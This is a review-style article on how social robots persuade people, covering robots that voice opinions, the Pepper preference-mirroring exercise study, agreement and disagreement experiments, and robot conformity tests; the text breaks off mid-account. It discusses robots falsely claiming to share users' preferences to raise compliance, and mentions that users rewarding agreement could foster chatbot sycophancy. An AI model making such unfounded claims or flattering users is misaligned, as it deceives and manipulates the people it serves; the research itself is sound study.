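# Persuasion by social robots, and whether robots should express personal opinions

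## What is a social robot, and what does it mean for one to state an opinion?

A social robot has a physical body and interacts with people through speech, gesture or other social behaviour. Care homes, clinics, schools and shops have tried social robots as exercise coaches, companions, tutors and sales assistants, and researchers have studied their power to persuade since the mid-2000s. Many of these robots talk as if they had tastes and views. A robot coach may tell a patient that it, too, prefers to exercise outdoors, or a robot waiter may tell a diner that it thinks fish is good for people. Psychologists want to know whether such statements change what people believe and do, and ethicists ask whether a machine that has never exercised or eaten should make them.

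### The machines and their jobs

Definitions of a social robot vary, but *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable one with two criteria. The machine must be physically present, which excludes a cartoon assistant on a screen, and its core purpose must be social interaction, which excludes a factory arm or a rehabilitation device that moves a patient's limb. The paper reviews 39 studies that used robots to try to change a health habit, with 22 different robots among them. Nao, a small humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, appeared in 12 studies and Pepper, from the same company, in five, while most of the others appeared only once. Findings about "robots" are therefore often about one particular robot, with its own body and voice.

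Pepper is a white humanoid on wheels that stands 1.2 metres tall and weighs 28 kilograms. Furhat, made by a Swedish company of the same name, is only a head and neck, with an animated face projected onto a mask from inside. The androids ERICA and Geminoid F, which appear often in the work of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro and his colleagues, are among the most human-looking social robots. In *Opinion attribution improves motivation to exchange subjective opinions with humanoid robots*, Uchida, Minato and Ishiguro (2024) compare ERICA, which can move in 44 independent ways, with Sota, a table-top robot that can move in eight and has a flashing light for a mouth.

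A socially assistive robot is a social robot that helps people through social interaction rather than physical work, for example by asking a patient to lift an arm instead of lifting it for them. *Effective Persuasion Strategies for Socially Assistive Robots* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) describes coaching as essentially a form of persuasion, because the robot succeeds only if the person complies with a request to start, change or keep up some behaviour. Human therapists also use persuasion when they talk reluctant patients into doing their exercises. A shop robot that recommends one product over another is persuading too, but it needs the listener to spend money rather than effort.

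Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, count any process that creates or modifies emotions, thoughts or behaviour as persuasion. Psychologists have often used the word more narrowly, for a change of attitude that follows a message. The difference matters here because a patient may do ten more squats to please a robot without changing their attitude to squats. Robot researchers would usually record that as a success and call it compliance, meaning that the person does what the robot asks or suggests.

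Much of what a robot coach says contains no opinion. In the 39 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, robots counted repetitions, explained movements and reported how long somebody had cycled. But in 15 of them the robot also made suggestions, such as drinking some water. A suggestion contains a judgement, and a small change of wording can present that judgement as the robot's own.

### Three kinds of robot opinion

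A robot states an opinion when it utters a first-person judgement or preference, whether or not anything in the machine corresponds to it. Uchida and colleagues define a subjective opinion as an individual's evaluation of a target, and give the example that the pasta is tasty. The word "I" is not essential here, because food is tasty to whoever tastes it, and a listener will normally assume that is the speaker.

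In preference mirroring, the robot says that it holds whatever preference the user has just stated. For an exercise experiment, Winkle and colleagues scripted the robot Pepper to ask people whether it is better to exercise outdoors or indoors, and then to answer "I also chose" followed by whatever they had said. A personal stance does not change to match the user's. It may concern a matter of taste, such as "The cake is delicious", an example that Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues (2025) give in *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots*. People may find it hard to believe that a machine that does not eat holds this opinion. A personal stance may also concern a contested matter such as politics or morals, where people who disagree generally think the other side is mistaken, and where the answer affects more than the person who gives it.

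Each kind has neighbours that cover the same subject without being robot opinions.

| Kind | Robot opinion | Plain fact | Someone else's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference mirroring | "I also chose outdoors." | "You chose outdoors." | "Your physiotherapist prefers outdoors too." |
| Personal stance on taste | "The cake is delicious." | "The cake contains almonds." | "The last guest called the cake delicious." |
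| Personal stance on a contested matter | "I think voting should be compulsory." | "Voting is compulsory in Australia." | "Some politicians want compulsory voting." |

A listener can check the plain facts against a recipe or a statute book, and can in principle ask the physiotherapist or the guest. There is no comparable way to check the robot's opinion of the cake, which depends on whether a robot is the sort of thing that can find a cake delicious. Mirroring goes further, because a robot that says "I also chose" is claiming that something happened. Pepper's script invited people to compare their answers with the robot's, as though it had filled in the same form earlier.

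A robot's opinion can differ from a statement of fact almost only in its wording. *The Impact of Affective Verbal Expressions in Social Robots* (van Maris, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions of a conversation in which the robot Pepper talked people through a lunch menu. When somebody picked the salmon, one version said "I think eating fish is good for you" and the other said "Eating fish is healthy". Both then gave the same reason, a lower risk of heart attacks and strokes. The two versions separate the personal form of a claim from its content, but the distinction is slight, because most people would call the first sentence a health claim with "I think" in front of it rather than a matter of taste. The impersonal version is not neutral either, since a robot that lists only the benefits of fish pushes the diner towards it.

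Text chatbots illustrate stances on contested issues more clearly than robots do. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a debated topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, reinforced it or stayed balanced. Of those who talked with the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the reinforcing one. Only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant. The opposing chatbot's position depended on the user's, as in mirroring, except that it always disagreed. It is therefore an imperfect model of a machine with a settled position, and it also had no physical body.

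### Why a cue can do the work of an argument

The statement "I also chose outdoors" gives no reason to exercise, but it could still make somebody exercise more. Researchers explain how using the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue, in particular the arguments in a message.

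Suppose Pepper recommends the salmon, telling a diner that fish protects the heart. The diner may have a motive to think this over, such as a heart condition or a general enjoyment of thinking, but noise, distraction or ignorance of the subject can still prevent them from doing so. A diner with both motive and ability takes the central route, which means they compare the argument with what they already know and form their own thoughts about it. Their attitude to fish improves if most of these thoughts are favourable and they remember them, but gets worse if most are unfavourable, which can happen when the argument is weak.

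A diner who lacks the motive or the ability to weigh the arguments may still change their attitude by the peripheral route. This requires a peripheral cue, which is anything in the situation that can shift an attitude without this weighing, such as a pleasant mood, a likeable speaker or the number of reasons given. Without a cue, the diner keeps their original attitude.

The two routes are the ends of a scale, and Petty and Cacioppo postulate that cues count for more as scrutiny falls. In their explanation, an unmotivated listener need not be foolish. People want to hold correct attitudes, but they meet far too many messages to examine each one, and a rule such as "experts are usually right" gives a passable answer with almost no effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students in an exam. One has studied and works out each answer from what they know. The other does not know the material,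 or does not care, and follows a rule unrelated to the subject, choosing answers by their position on the page.

Many of the people robot coaches meet are like the second student. Winkle and colleagues point out that many patients have little interest in thinking about why they should do their exercises. The cues that matter most for such patients concern the source of the message, and the model groups them under likeability and credibility. Credibility rests mainly on expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill, which means seeming to care about the listener. Similarity between speaker and listener is another cue, although psychologists have not settled whether it works by making the speaker more likeable or more credible. A robot can display any of these in a few lines of dialogue. For example, Pepper can show expertise by saying that physiotherapists programmed it, goodwill by saying that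 it is glad the patient feels well today, or similarity by saying that it chose the same answer.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann measured the trade-off in an advertising experiment, reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983). They showed 160 students a magazine advertisement for an invented razor. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift afterwards, which gave them a reason to care about it; the others expected to choose toothpaste. The advertisement made either strong arguments, such as that the razor gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, or weak ones, such as that it floats. The endorsers were either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The students then rated the razor from −4 to +4.

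Among students with no stake in razors, celebrities raised the average rating by about 1.1 points over ordinary citizens, but they made no significant difference among students who expected to take a razor home. Ratings were about 3.1 points higher with strong arguments than with weak ones in the group with a stake, and only about 0.9 higher in the group without, so even the uninterested students gave the arguments some weight. The celebrities improved attitudes to the razor but did not make students say they were more likely to buy it, so a robot that people like may not change what they intend to do.

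Petty and Cacioppo also expect changes made through the central route to last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour better, because a person who has thought an argument through has connected it with other things they know. A cue has to be repeated to keep its effect. Advertisers can repeat a cue, and so can a robot that sees the same patient every morning. An experiment that ends after one session cannot show whether a change lasts.

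Under the elaboration likelihood model, a single feature, such as a robot's stated opinion, can act as a cue, as an argument, or as something that makes people think more or less. In an earlier shampoo study by Petty and Cacioppo, attractive endorsers swayed even the students who had reason to care, possibly because the endorsers' hair was evidence for the shampoo. Likewise, "I think eating fish is good for you" may persuade through the speaker or through the reason that follows, and a robot that contradicts its listener may provoke closer thought. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to vary the quality of the reasons as well as the robot's manner, which few have done. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study of what makes a robot convincing to high-school students, reports that only one of the 54 studies in an earlier review of persuasive robots dealt even partly with structured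 argument.

Vonschallen and colleagues summarise alternatives to this model. In the heuristic-systematic model, a person can weigh arguments and rely on shortcuts at the same time. The Unimodel drops the two routes and treats "an expert says so" as one more piece of evidence, which a listener may or may not make the effort to assess. On that view, someone who is persuaded by a robot because it seems to resemble them is reasoning, though from poor evidence. The disagreement matters for ethics because critics of persuasive robots often object that cues bypass a person's judgement.

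### How researchers test a talking robot

Many experiments use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls the robot while the participant believes that it acts by itself. This avoids errors from unreliable speech recognition and lets every participant hear nearly the same lines. Some studies automate part of the work. In the lunch-menu experiment, van Maris and colleagues programmed Pepper's comments in advance, and the experimenter only prompted the robot to continue. Wizard of Oz experiments are less realistic, however, because a robot with a hidden person listening misunderstands people less often than the same robot would alone.

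The lunch-menu experiment had a between-subject design, in which fifteen people heard the robot's "I think" version and fifteen others heard the impersonal one. No participant could compare the two and guess what the experimenters were testing. But the groups may differ by chance, and a study with fifteen people in each will reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly one standard deviation. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the wording makes no difference.

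Uchida and colleagues used a within-subject design, in which every participant judges every version. They had 95 people rate both ERICA and Sota on 100 possible opinions, such as the taste of food and the difficulty of mathematics, and balanced the order in which people saw the two robots. Each person therefore applied the same standard to both, though seeing the first robot may have affected how they rated the second. Such surveys also tire participants. Sakamoto and colleagues asked 90 questions about a robot and then the same 90 about the participants themselves. They showed each person only one robot, partly to prevent careless answers. Both surveys ran online with video clips of five to seven seconds, so they measure what people assume a robot can judge before they have talked to it.

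Researchers also have to decide what to measure. They can measure behaviour, such as how many exercises people complete or whether they follow a suggestion. Conformity experiments measure whether people move their answers towards those others have given, without being asked to. Researchers can also use questionnaires, in which people rate the robot, typically on five-point scales, for qualities such as friendliness or honesty. These are not always easy to answer. One participant in a study by Winkle and colleagues remarked that it was odd to be asked whether a machine is honest.

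Questionnaires and measures of behaviour do not always agree. Winkle and colleagues list nine earlier experiments on robot behaviour and persuasion. Five of these tested whether people's views of the robot correlated with their behaviour, and four found that they did. In the fifth, a robot got people to work longer at a dull task by stroking their hands, but how long they worked was unrelated to how friendly or trustworthy they found it. A study that uses only questionnaires, as the lunch-menu experiment did, could miss such an effect.

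All of these designs assume that the experimenter knows beforehand what the robot will say. That was true when people wrote the lines, but now a language model often generates them during the conversation. As Vonschallen and colleagues point out, an experimenter can steer the model's output through instructions and training data but cannot determine its exact wording.

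## Does a robot that claims to share your preferences persuade you more?

People tend to like and trust others who resemble them in background or attitudes, a pattern psychologists call the similarity-attraction effect. A robot might therefore benefit from saying it shares a person's preferences. The strongest evidence for this comes from one experiment, in which people did about ten more repetitions of an exercise after the robot Pepper claimed to share their tastes. However, the experiment could not separate the effect of that claim from that of the other things Pepper said. In a larger experiment, agreeing with people worked no better than staying neutral.

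### Early experiments with matching tastes

In an early test, Bernier and Scassellati (2010), *The similarity-attraction effect in human-robot interaction*, 28 people ranked toys by preference and then interacted with a small, expressive robot to find out which toys it preferred. The robot displayed either the same preferences as the person or the exact opposite. People whose preferences it shared rated it as friendlier than the others did, but they did not enjoy the interaction more.

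In 2018, Sangseok You and Lionel Robert recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each to one of eight groups. The groups differed in how closely the robot resembled the participant, both outwardly and in working style, and in how dangerous the work was, according to *Robots with personality seem more trustworthy* (2018), a summary by the University of Michigan School of Information. Participants imagined working beside the robot in a warehouse and answered questions about how they liked to work. When the robot was meant to share their working style, it claimed after each answer to have chosen the same one. Winkle and colleagues report that people trusted the robot more when it shared their working style, and that those who trusted it more were more willing to work with it.

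*Trusting and Working with Robots* (You and Robert, 2024) used the same procedure with 347 American warehouse workers to compare a robot with a human co-worker. Each worker watched a video of the co-worker and answered five questions about working style. The robot replied "I also chose the same statement" or "I chose the different statement", and a table at the end showed both sets of answers side by side. Having different working styles lowered trust in the robot less than in the human. A second experiment, with 422 workers, tested personality instead of working style and gave the same result. You and Robert suggest that people doubt whether a robot has preferences of its own and attribute them to its programmers instead. If they are right, a robot should also gain less than a person would from claiming to share someone's tastes.

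These experiments do not establish that agreement helps. They compared a robot that agreed with people to one that disagreed, so the whole difference could come from people's dislike of the robot that disagreed. Psychological work from 1990, which You and Robert cite, found that people gave differences more weight than similarities when judging others. To test whether a shared preference adds anything, an experiment would also need a robot that takes no position. The robots would also have to ask people for something to test whether the shared preference makes them more persuasive.

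### Pepper and the wrist turns

Winkle and colleagues met both conditions in 2019. They used the mirroring procedure from You and Robert's first experiment with a Pepper robot that stood in front of the listener. They recruited 92 people in Bristol, nearly half of them aged 25 to 34, and excluded two because of technical errors. Each person met Pepper in a screened-off area while a hidden operator outside controlled its replies. Pepper asked them to do repeated wrist turns, an exercise for tennis elbow, a strain of the forearm tendons. The experimenters accepted only people without wrist problems, so hardly anyone had a medical reason to do the exercise. Participants therefore had little motive to weigh arguments, and according to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a peripheral cue such as similarity should have affected them strongly.

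Before the exercise, Pepper held one of four short conversations, all the same length and with three questions each. In the similarity version, it proposed comparing preferences. It asked whether it is better to exercise alone or with others, whether it is better with television or music or with full concentration, and whether it is better outdoors or indoors. After each answer, it said "I also chose" and repeated the answer. It ended with "It seems like we have similar ideas about exercising."

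In the control version, Pepper gave its height and weight and a few facts about transport and the weather in Bristol. It asked whether the person had worked with such a robot before, how they had travelled there and what the weather was like. In the goodwill version, Pepper asked about the person's feelings, including whether they enjoyed exercising, and matched its replies to the mood of the answers. In the expertise version, Pepper said that physiotherapists had programmed it, asked whether the person had worked with one, and gave facts about tennis elbow.

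Pepper then introduced the exercise to everyone in the same way, saying "I'd like you to do the best you can". People could stop whenever they liked. Pepper encouraged them aloud after 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 turns, only moved its head after 20 and 25, and ended the session after 30. The experimenters measured compliance by the number of turns. The table gives their results, with effect sizes calculated from the means and standard deviations.

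| Pepper's opening conversation | People | Mean wrist turns | Standard deviation | Effect size against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 22 | 15.1 | 8.4 | |
| Similarity | 20 | 25.3 | 7.5 | 1.3 (0.6 to 1.9) |
| Goodwill | 28 | 24.9 | 8.2 | 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) |
| Expertise | 20 | 19.5 | 8.9 | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) |

The similarity and goodwill groups each did significantly more turns than the control group (p < 0.001 for both). The expertise group did not differ significantly from any other group. Its interval includes both no effect and a large one, so the experiment does not show that expertise fails to persuade. Winkle and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken Pepper's expertise for granted. Participants had already rated it 4.0 out of 5 on average before the session.

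### How large is the effect?

The effect size, d, is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations. The gap between the similarity and control groups is 25.3 − 15.1 = 10.2 turns. The pooled standard deviation is √[(19 × 7.5² + 21 × 8.4²) / 40], or about 8.0, so d is about 1.3. Its standard error is about 0.34, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9. Psychologists conventionally call an effect above 0.8 large, but even an effect of 0.6 would be useful to an exercise coach. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, so a repeat of this one would probably find a smaller one.

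The cap of 30 turns makes the estimate harder to interpret. The similarity group's mean was less than five turns below the cap, so many of its members probably reached 30 and might have continued. If so, the cap reduced the measured difference between the groups, but it also reduced the spread of scores, and a smaller standard deviation makes d larger for the same difference. Without the cap, d could have been higher or lower. The formula for the interval also works best with bell-shaped scores, and Winkle and colleagues report that theirs were not. They published the full data, so anyone can count how many people reached 30.

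The analysis has two problems, but neither undermines the main result. Winkle and colleagues adjusted the comparison for exercise speed, since faster people fit in more turns, and obtained F(3, 88) = 13.1, where F is the ratio of the differences between groups to the spread within them. But they calculated speed by dividing the number of turns by the time taken, so the adjustment partly contains the outcome. The second number in the brackets is also slightly too high for 90 people in four groups. Comparing the published means without any adjustment still gives an F of about 7.8, and a value that high would arise by chance in fewer than one experiment in a thousand.

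### More exercise, but no better ratings

After the session, the four groups did not differ significantly in how likeable, expert, trustworthy, caring or sociable they found Pepper. If similarity persuades by making a speaker more likeable or credible, the people who heard "I also chose" should have rated the robot more highly. None of the ratings predicted how many turns a person did, and neither did how genuine people judged Pepper's show of similarity or goodwill to be.

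Winkle and colleagues offer three explanations. The questionnaire may have been unsuitable, the dialogue may have worked without people noticing, or people may have based their ratings on something else, such as the encouragement during the exercise, which was the same for everyone. The first explanation fits the goodwill questions, which include whether the robot "cares about me". Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was −0.02 for these questions. But people answered the likeability and trustworthiness questions consistently, with alphas of 0.89 and 0.87. People in all groups also liked Pepper more after the session, which suggests that the likeability scale could register a change.

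The null results are also inconclusive. The difference in trustworthiness narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), and a larger experiment might have detected it. The cap would also weaken any correlation between ratings and turns, because everyone who reached 30 got the same score. Still, the experiment provides no support for the theory that led to it. People did more exercise for a robot that claimed to be like them, but there is no evidence that they did so because they liked or trusted it more.

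Other researchers have found the reverse, with similarity improving ratings but not persuasion. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) describes an online experiment by Ruijten in which people ranked restaurants with help from a computer system. People gave better ratings to a system whose personality matched their own, whether dominant or submissive, but the match did not make the system more persuasive.

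Even the link between similarity and liking varies from person to person. In *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality?*, Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) had 30 people rate 45 robot gestures. Fifteen participants tended to rate the robot higher when its gestures suggested a personality like their own, nine tended to rate it lower, and six showed no significant link. Making a robot resemble its user could therefore put some users off. The study looked at personality, though, and nobody seems to have checked whether mirroring people's preferences also puts some of them off.

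### What else differed between the conversations?

The similarity and control conversations differed in much more than the claim to share preferences. The similarity conversation was about exercise and the control conversation was about travel and the weather, so the similarity group had been thinking about how they like to exercise just before Pepper asked them to do some. Pepper had also asked the similarity group for their opinions, which may be flattering whatever the reply. It had also shown that it was listening, because "I also chose outdoors" repeats the person's own answer. The control robot responded with "Ok" or "I see", which it could say without understanding the answer.

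Pepper talked to the expertise group about tennis elbow and its treatment, so their results give some idea of how much the topic mattered. They averaged 19.5 turns, between the control and similarity groups and not significantly different from either. Talking about exercise might therefore account for some, but probably not all, of the ten-turn difference.

The goodwill group is more informative, because Pepper never claimed to share a preference with them, yet they did almost as many turns as the similarity group. The gap of 0.4 turns is about 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.6. The experimenters placed seven men in the goodwill group of 28 to correct an imbalance between the sexes, rather than assigning them at random, but those seven are unlikely to explain a mean so far above the control group's. In both conversations, Pepper asked people about themselves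 and adapted its reply to what they said. Perhaps this responsiveness produced the extra effort, and the claim of similarity was only one way of showing it.

Winkle and colleagues describe an older pilot study by Gockley and Matarić that offers some evidence for this. Participants did arm exercises of the kind used after a stroke, with a mobile robot for company. Those who rated the robot as more engaged in what they were doing exercised more. But this was only a correlation, and people who exercise a lot may simply see the robot as more engaged.

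The goodwill result does not prove that a robot can persuade equally well without making claims about itself, because Pepper told the goodwill group that it was pleased to meet them and was looking forward to working together. Such claims about feelings are as hard to check as claims about preferences. The experiment did not include a robot that asked the same three questions and replied "You chose outdoors". That robot would still talk about exercise, ask for opinions and show that it had listened, without claiming to have made the same choice. If people worked as hard for it as for the mirroring robot, designers could drop the claim without making the robot less persuasive.

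A smaller weakness is that the hidden operator, who counted the turns and judged when somebody had stopped, also handled Pepper's replies and so must have known which conversation each person had heard. A fixed protocol limited the room for bias, and miscounting could hardly produce a difference of ten turns. But the operator could have added a few turns by waiting slightly longer before letting Pepper ask whether somebody wanted to finish.

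### Agreeing, or only not disagreeing?

In the wrist-turn experiment, Pepper never disagreed with anybody. *When the Robot Says "No"* included disagreement and had more than twice as many participants. In this study, 241 people discussed either a human-centred or a technical topic with Pepper, which agreed with their opinions, disagreed with them or responded neutrally. The researchers measured how much people trusted Pepper, how expert they thought it was, and whether they complied with requests to share personal data and to donate money.

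Disagreement lowered trust, perceived expertise and people's willingness to share their data, whatever the topic. The abstract does not list donations among the things disagreement reduced. Agreement did no better than neutrality on any of the measures.

This null result deserves more weight than most. If the 241 people were split evenly, about 80 heard each kind of response. A comparison between two groups of 80 has a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would miss an effect of 0.6, the bottom of the interval for the wrist turns, only about once in thirty attempts, so agreement probably did not have an effect that large on trust. The evidence on compliance is weaker if people only said yes or no to sharing data, because such answers carry less information than a score.

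The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Neither found that people rated an agreeable Pepper significantly better than a neutral one, and they differ only on compliance. One of at least two possible reasons is that the neutral robots behaved differently. In the larger experiment, *When the Robot Says "No"*, people gave the neutral Pepper their opinions and it responded without taking sides, whereas the control robot in Bristol never asked for an opinion. If people comply more because they were asked and heard, the agreeable robot would increase compliance in the Bristol experiment but not in the larger one.

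The other explanation is that the requests differed. Turning a wrist takes little effort and relates to the subject on which Pepper had just claimed to agree. Giving up personal data or money is a bigger sacrifice, and a shared opinion about something else is a poor reason to make it. Mirroring might therefore help a robot that coaches exercise but not one that collects donations. The first explanation needs fewer assumptions because it also explains why the goodwill conversation worked, but no published experiment has tested the two against each other.

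Research on personality also suggests that people penalise a disagreeable robot. In *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025), people interacted with the social robot Navel while it displayed different personalities. Extroversion made no difference to trust, but people trusted a disagreeable Navel less in every respect the researchers measured, including how capable and sincere they found it. A robot can express a different preference politely, though, for example by saying that it would rather exercise indoors, and the experiment does not show how that would affect trust.

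Eder and colleagues tested opinions directly, with a text chatbot instead of a robot. They had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is a worthwhile investment, with an assistant that ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for one side. People who agreed with that side rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. This preference could reward language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. A shared personality had little or no effect, and introverts rated the introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent. Like the early robot studies, this experiment had no neutral assistant, so it may again have measured a penalty for disagreement rather than a benefit from agreement.

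Some evidence suggests that agreement has an effect of its own. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), people judged whether something was a threat, heard whether a robot agreed, and could then change their minds. Their initial confidence averaged 56%. Among those who kept their judgement, confidence rose by about 16 percentage points if the robot had agreed and fell by about 8 points if it had disagreed. But a second opinion on a matter of fact is evidence, even from a machine. A robot's claim to prefer the outdoors does not support a person's own preference in this way, because people cannot be mistaken about liking outdoor exercise as they can about a threat.

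A machine can disagree with people and still persuade them. In the experiment with 83 people and opinionated chatbots, the chatbot that opposed its users changed more opinions than the balanced one. A chatbot that agrees with someone has little chance of changing their opinion on that subject, but it can use the goodwill it earns to persuade them on another, as Pepper did when it went from preferences to wrist turns. Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a robot urged people on with taunts such as "Can you even make it?" while they did squats, which they consider evidence that negative encouragement can motivate people. A robot that disagrees may therefore lose people's trust and still influence them, at least in a single session.

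### How often have researchers tested it?

Robots in health studies have rarely claimed to share people's preferences. Of the 39 studies in the review by Xu and colleagues, nine used a robot that tried to form a social bond with people, and only one of these robots made such a claim. That robot was Pepper in the wrist-turn experiment, and the review quotes its closing line about similar ideas, so the review cannot count as independent support. In three other studies, the robot referred to common ground that could truly exist, meaning the situation it shared with the person or an earlier conversation between them.

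The review is a limited guide to how rare mirroring is. Xu and colleagues searched paper titles for words related to health behaviour, so they would have missed a study of a robot that mirrors customers' tastes in a shop. Their last search was in October 2024. They also did not assess which strategies work, so a strategy's presence on their list is not evidence that it is effective.

No replication of the wrist-turn experiment appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, although the original dialogues, software and data are public. Researchers still disagree about whether similarity attracts people to machines. According to *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), people seem to prefer a similar agent for emotional support but often favour an authoritative or knowledgeable one for decisions about a task. An exercise coach has to both encourage and instruct,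 so it is unclear which preference applies. The Bristol results favoured similarity (25.3 turns, against 19.5 for expertise), but the difference was not significant.

Each person in Bristol met Pepper once, which is typical of the field. In the review, 14 of the 18 laboratory studies and 11 of the 20 field studies consisted of a single interaction. Mirroring may work less well over the weeks of a real exercise programme than in one session. Part of a talking robot's appeal is its novelty, which fades, and a robot that shares every preference may sound mechanical by the tenth session. Patients also talk to each other, and two people in the same clinic who like opposite things could find out that Pepper had told both of them "I also chose that".

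## How far do people follow a robot that states a view of its own?

A robot that gives everybody the same view avoids the awkwardness that preference mirroring could cause in a shared clinic, but it will sometimes contradict the person it is talking to. Researchers have mostly studied these disagreements by counting how often people switch from their own answer to the robot's. Adults hardly ever do so when they can see the right answer for themselves. When people were unsure, they switched in about a quarter of disagreements in two experiments, and in more than four-fifths in a third, where the robot also argued for its answer.

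### The line test, with people and with robots

Much of this work descends from an experiment that the American psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Each participant sat in a group whose other members were actors and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The actors answered first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People working alone got 99% of the answers right, but Asch's participants repeated the actors' wrong answer in roughly a third of those 12 rounds, although one in four never did. In later versions, people conformed much less if one actor disagreed with the others, and less if they could write their answers down privately.

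Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In normative conformity, people want the group to accept them, so they give the same answer as the group even if they think it is wrong. In informational conformity, people are unsure and treat the others' answers as evidence. Asch's line-comparison task mainly tests normative conformity, because anyone can see the right answer.

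*A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) found that people conformed to a group of actors but not to a group of robots. *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed figures for this kind of experiment. The two papers share five authors and may share participants, so they should not count as independent evidence.

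At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 19 students sat with four Nao robots, 23 sat with four actors, and 36 worked alone. Each robot wore its own outfit and spoke with the recorded voice of one of the actors, so the robots and actors sounded alike. Besides judging lines, the students gave the past tense of English verbs. The robots or actors answered first, adding the regular "-ed" ending even to verbs that never take it, as in "runned". The table shows how often the students used the regular ending too.

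| Type of verb | Alone | With four robots | With four actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted past tenses ("dived" or "dove") | 39% | 43% | 59% |
| Only an irregular past tense ("ran") | 6% | 11% | 27% |

The actors had a significant effect on the students' answers, and students followed the actors significantly more than they followed the robots. The robots' effect was not significant, though the results lean towards conformity and a group of 19 is too small to rule out a slight effect. On the easier lines, students made errors 2% of the time alone and 1% of the time with the robots.

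In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) gave the line test to 60 adults in Plymouth, England, who took it alone, with three actors or with three Nao robots (20 people in each group). When the actors gave a wrong answer, people were much less accurate than those who took the test alone. The robots had no significant effect, and people were if anything slightly more accurate with them. This counts against Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's hypothesis that people automatically respond to computers as they do to other people.

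The same researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 22 of them with the robots and 21 alone. The children with robots made more mistakes than those alone in the rounds where the robots were wrong, but not in the other rounds, so the robots were not simply distracting them. When the robots were wrong, 74% of these children's mistakes matched the robots' answer. Careless errors would match about half the time, because each round offered only two wrong lines.

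Vollmer and colleagues point out that the children may have deferred to the adult who presented the robots rather than to the robots. A Nao is also only 58 centimetres tall, and adults might respond more to a robot their own size. The experiment had no group of children with child actors, so it cannot show whether children follow robots as readily as they follow each other. It does suggest that findings from adults are a poor guide to how much protection children need.

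### When the answer is a matter of judgement

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that the earlier robots had failed because their answers were so obviously wrong. They had 30 people play a version of the card game Dixit with three MyKeepons, snowman-shaped toy robots 15 centimetres tall. In each round, the players received a word, such as "irony", and chose which of six whimsical drawings fitted it best. In six of the 20 rounds, the robots all picked a plausible card that the participant had not chosen. All participants could then change their answer, but only half saw the robots' choices, as anonymous crosses on a screen, before deciding.

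People who saw the robots' choices switched in 29% of these rounds, compared with 6% for those who did not (p = 0.002). The 29% rate is close to Asch's, but people seem to have switched for a different reason. When the researchers asked people in the first group whether and why they had changed their answers, 69% referred to the robots' intelligence or to the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned pressure. In one round all the participants picked the same, fairly obvious card, and none of them switched. Pressure may still have had some effect, because those who reported more of it on a rating scale also switched more often.

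Salomons and colleagues explain the results by how sure people are of their own answer and how much they trust the group's competence. Asch's participants were sure about the lines, but they also trusted their fellow students' eyesight, so they wavered. People who judged lines with robots were just as sure but had less reason to trust the group. In the card game nobody could be sure, so moderate trust was enough for people to follow the robots.

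But ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the robots in the New Zealand experiment also had no significant effect when verbs had two accepted past tenses or lines were hard to tell apart. The experiment differed from the card game in at least two other ways. After three practice rounds, its robots chose the wrong line every time, whereas the MyKeepons were right in half of the rounds in which they opposed the participant. The New Zealand students also answered only once, after the robots, while the card players answered first and could then reconsider. Given the 6%, the chance to reconsider had little effect by itself, but it may have made it easier for people to use the robots' answers.

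In the card game, the robots said nothing in the rounds that mattered, and participants saw only crosses. Three crosses from an ordinary computer program might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 students and researchers from Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots. Each person looked at sets of pictures that represented human values and chose which of two words fitted each set better. An earlier group of 60 people had found the two words about equally apt. After the person had chosen, the robots announced their own choices aloud, and the person could change their answer.

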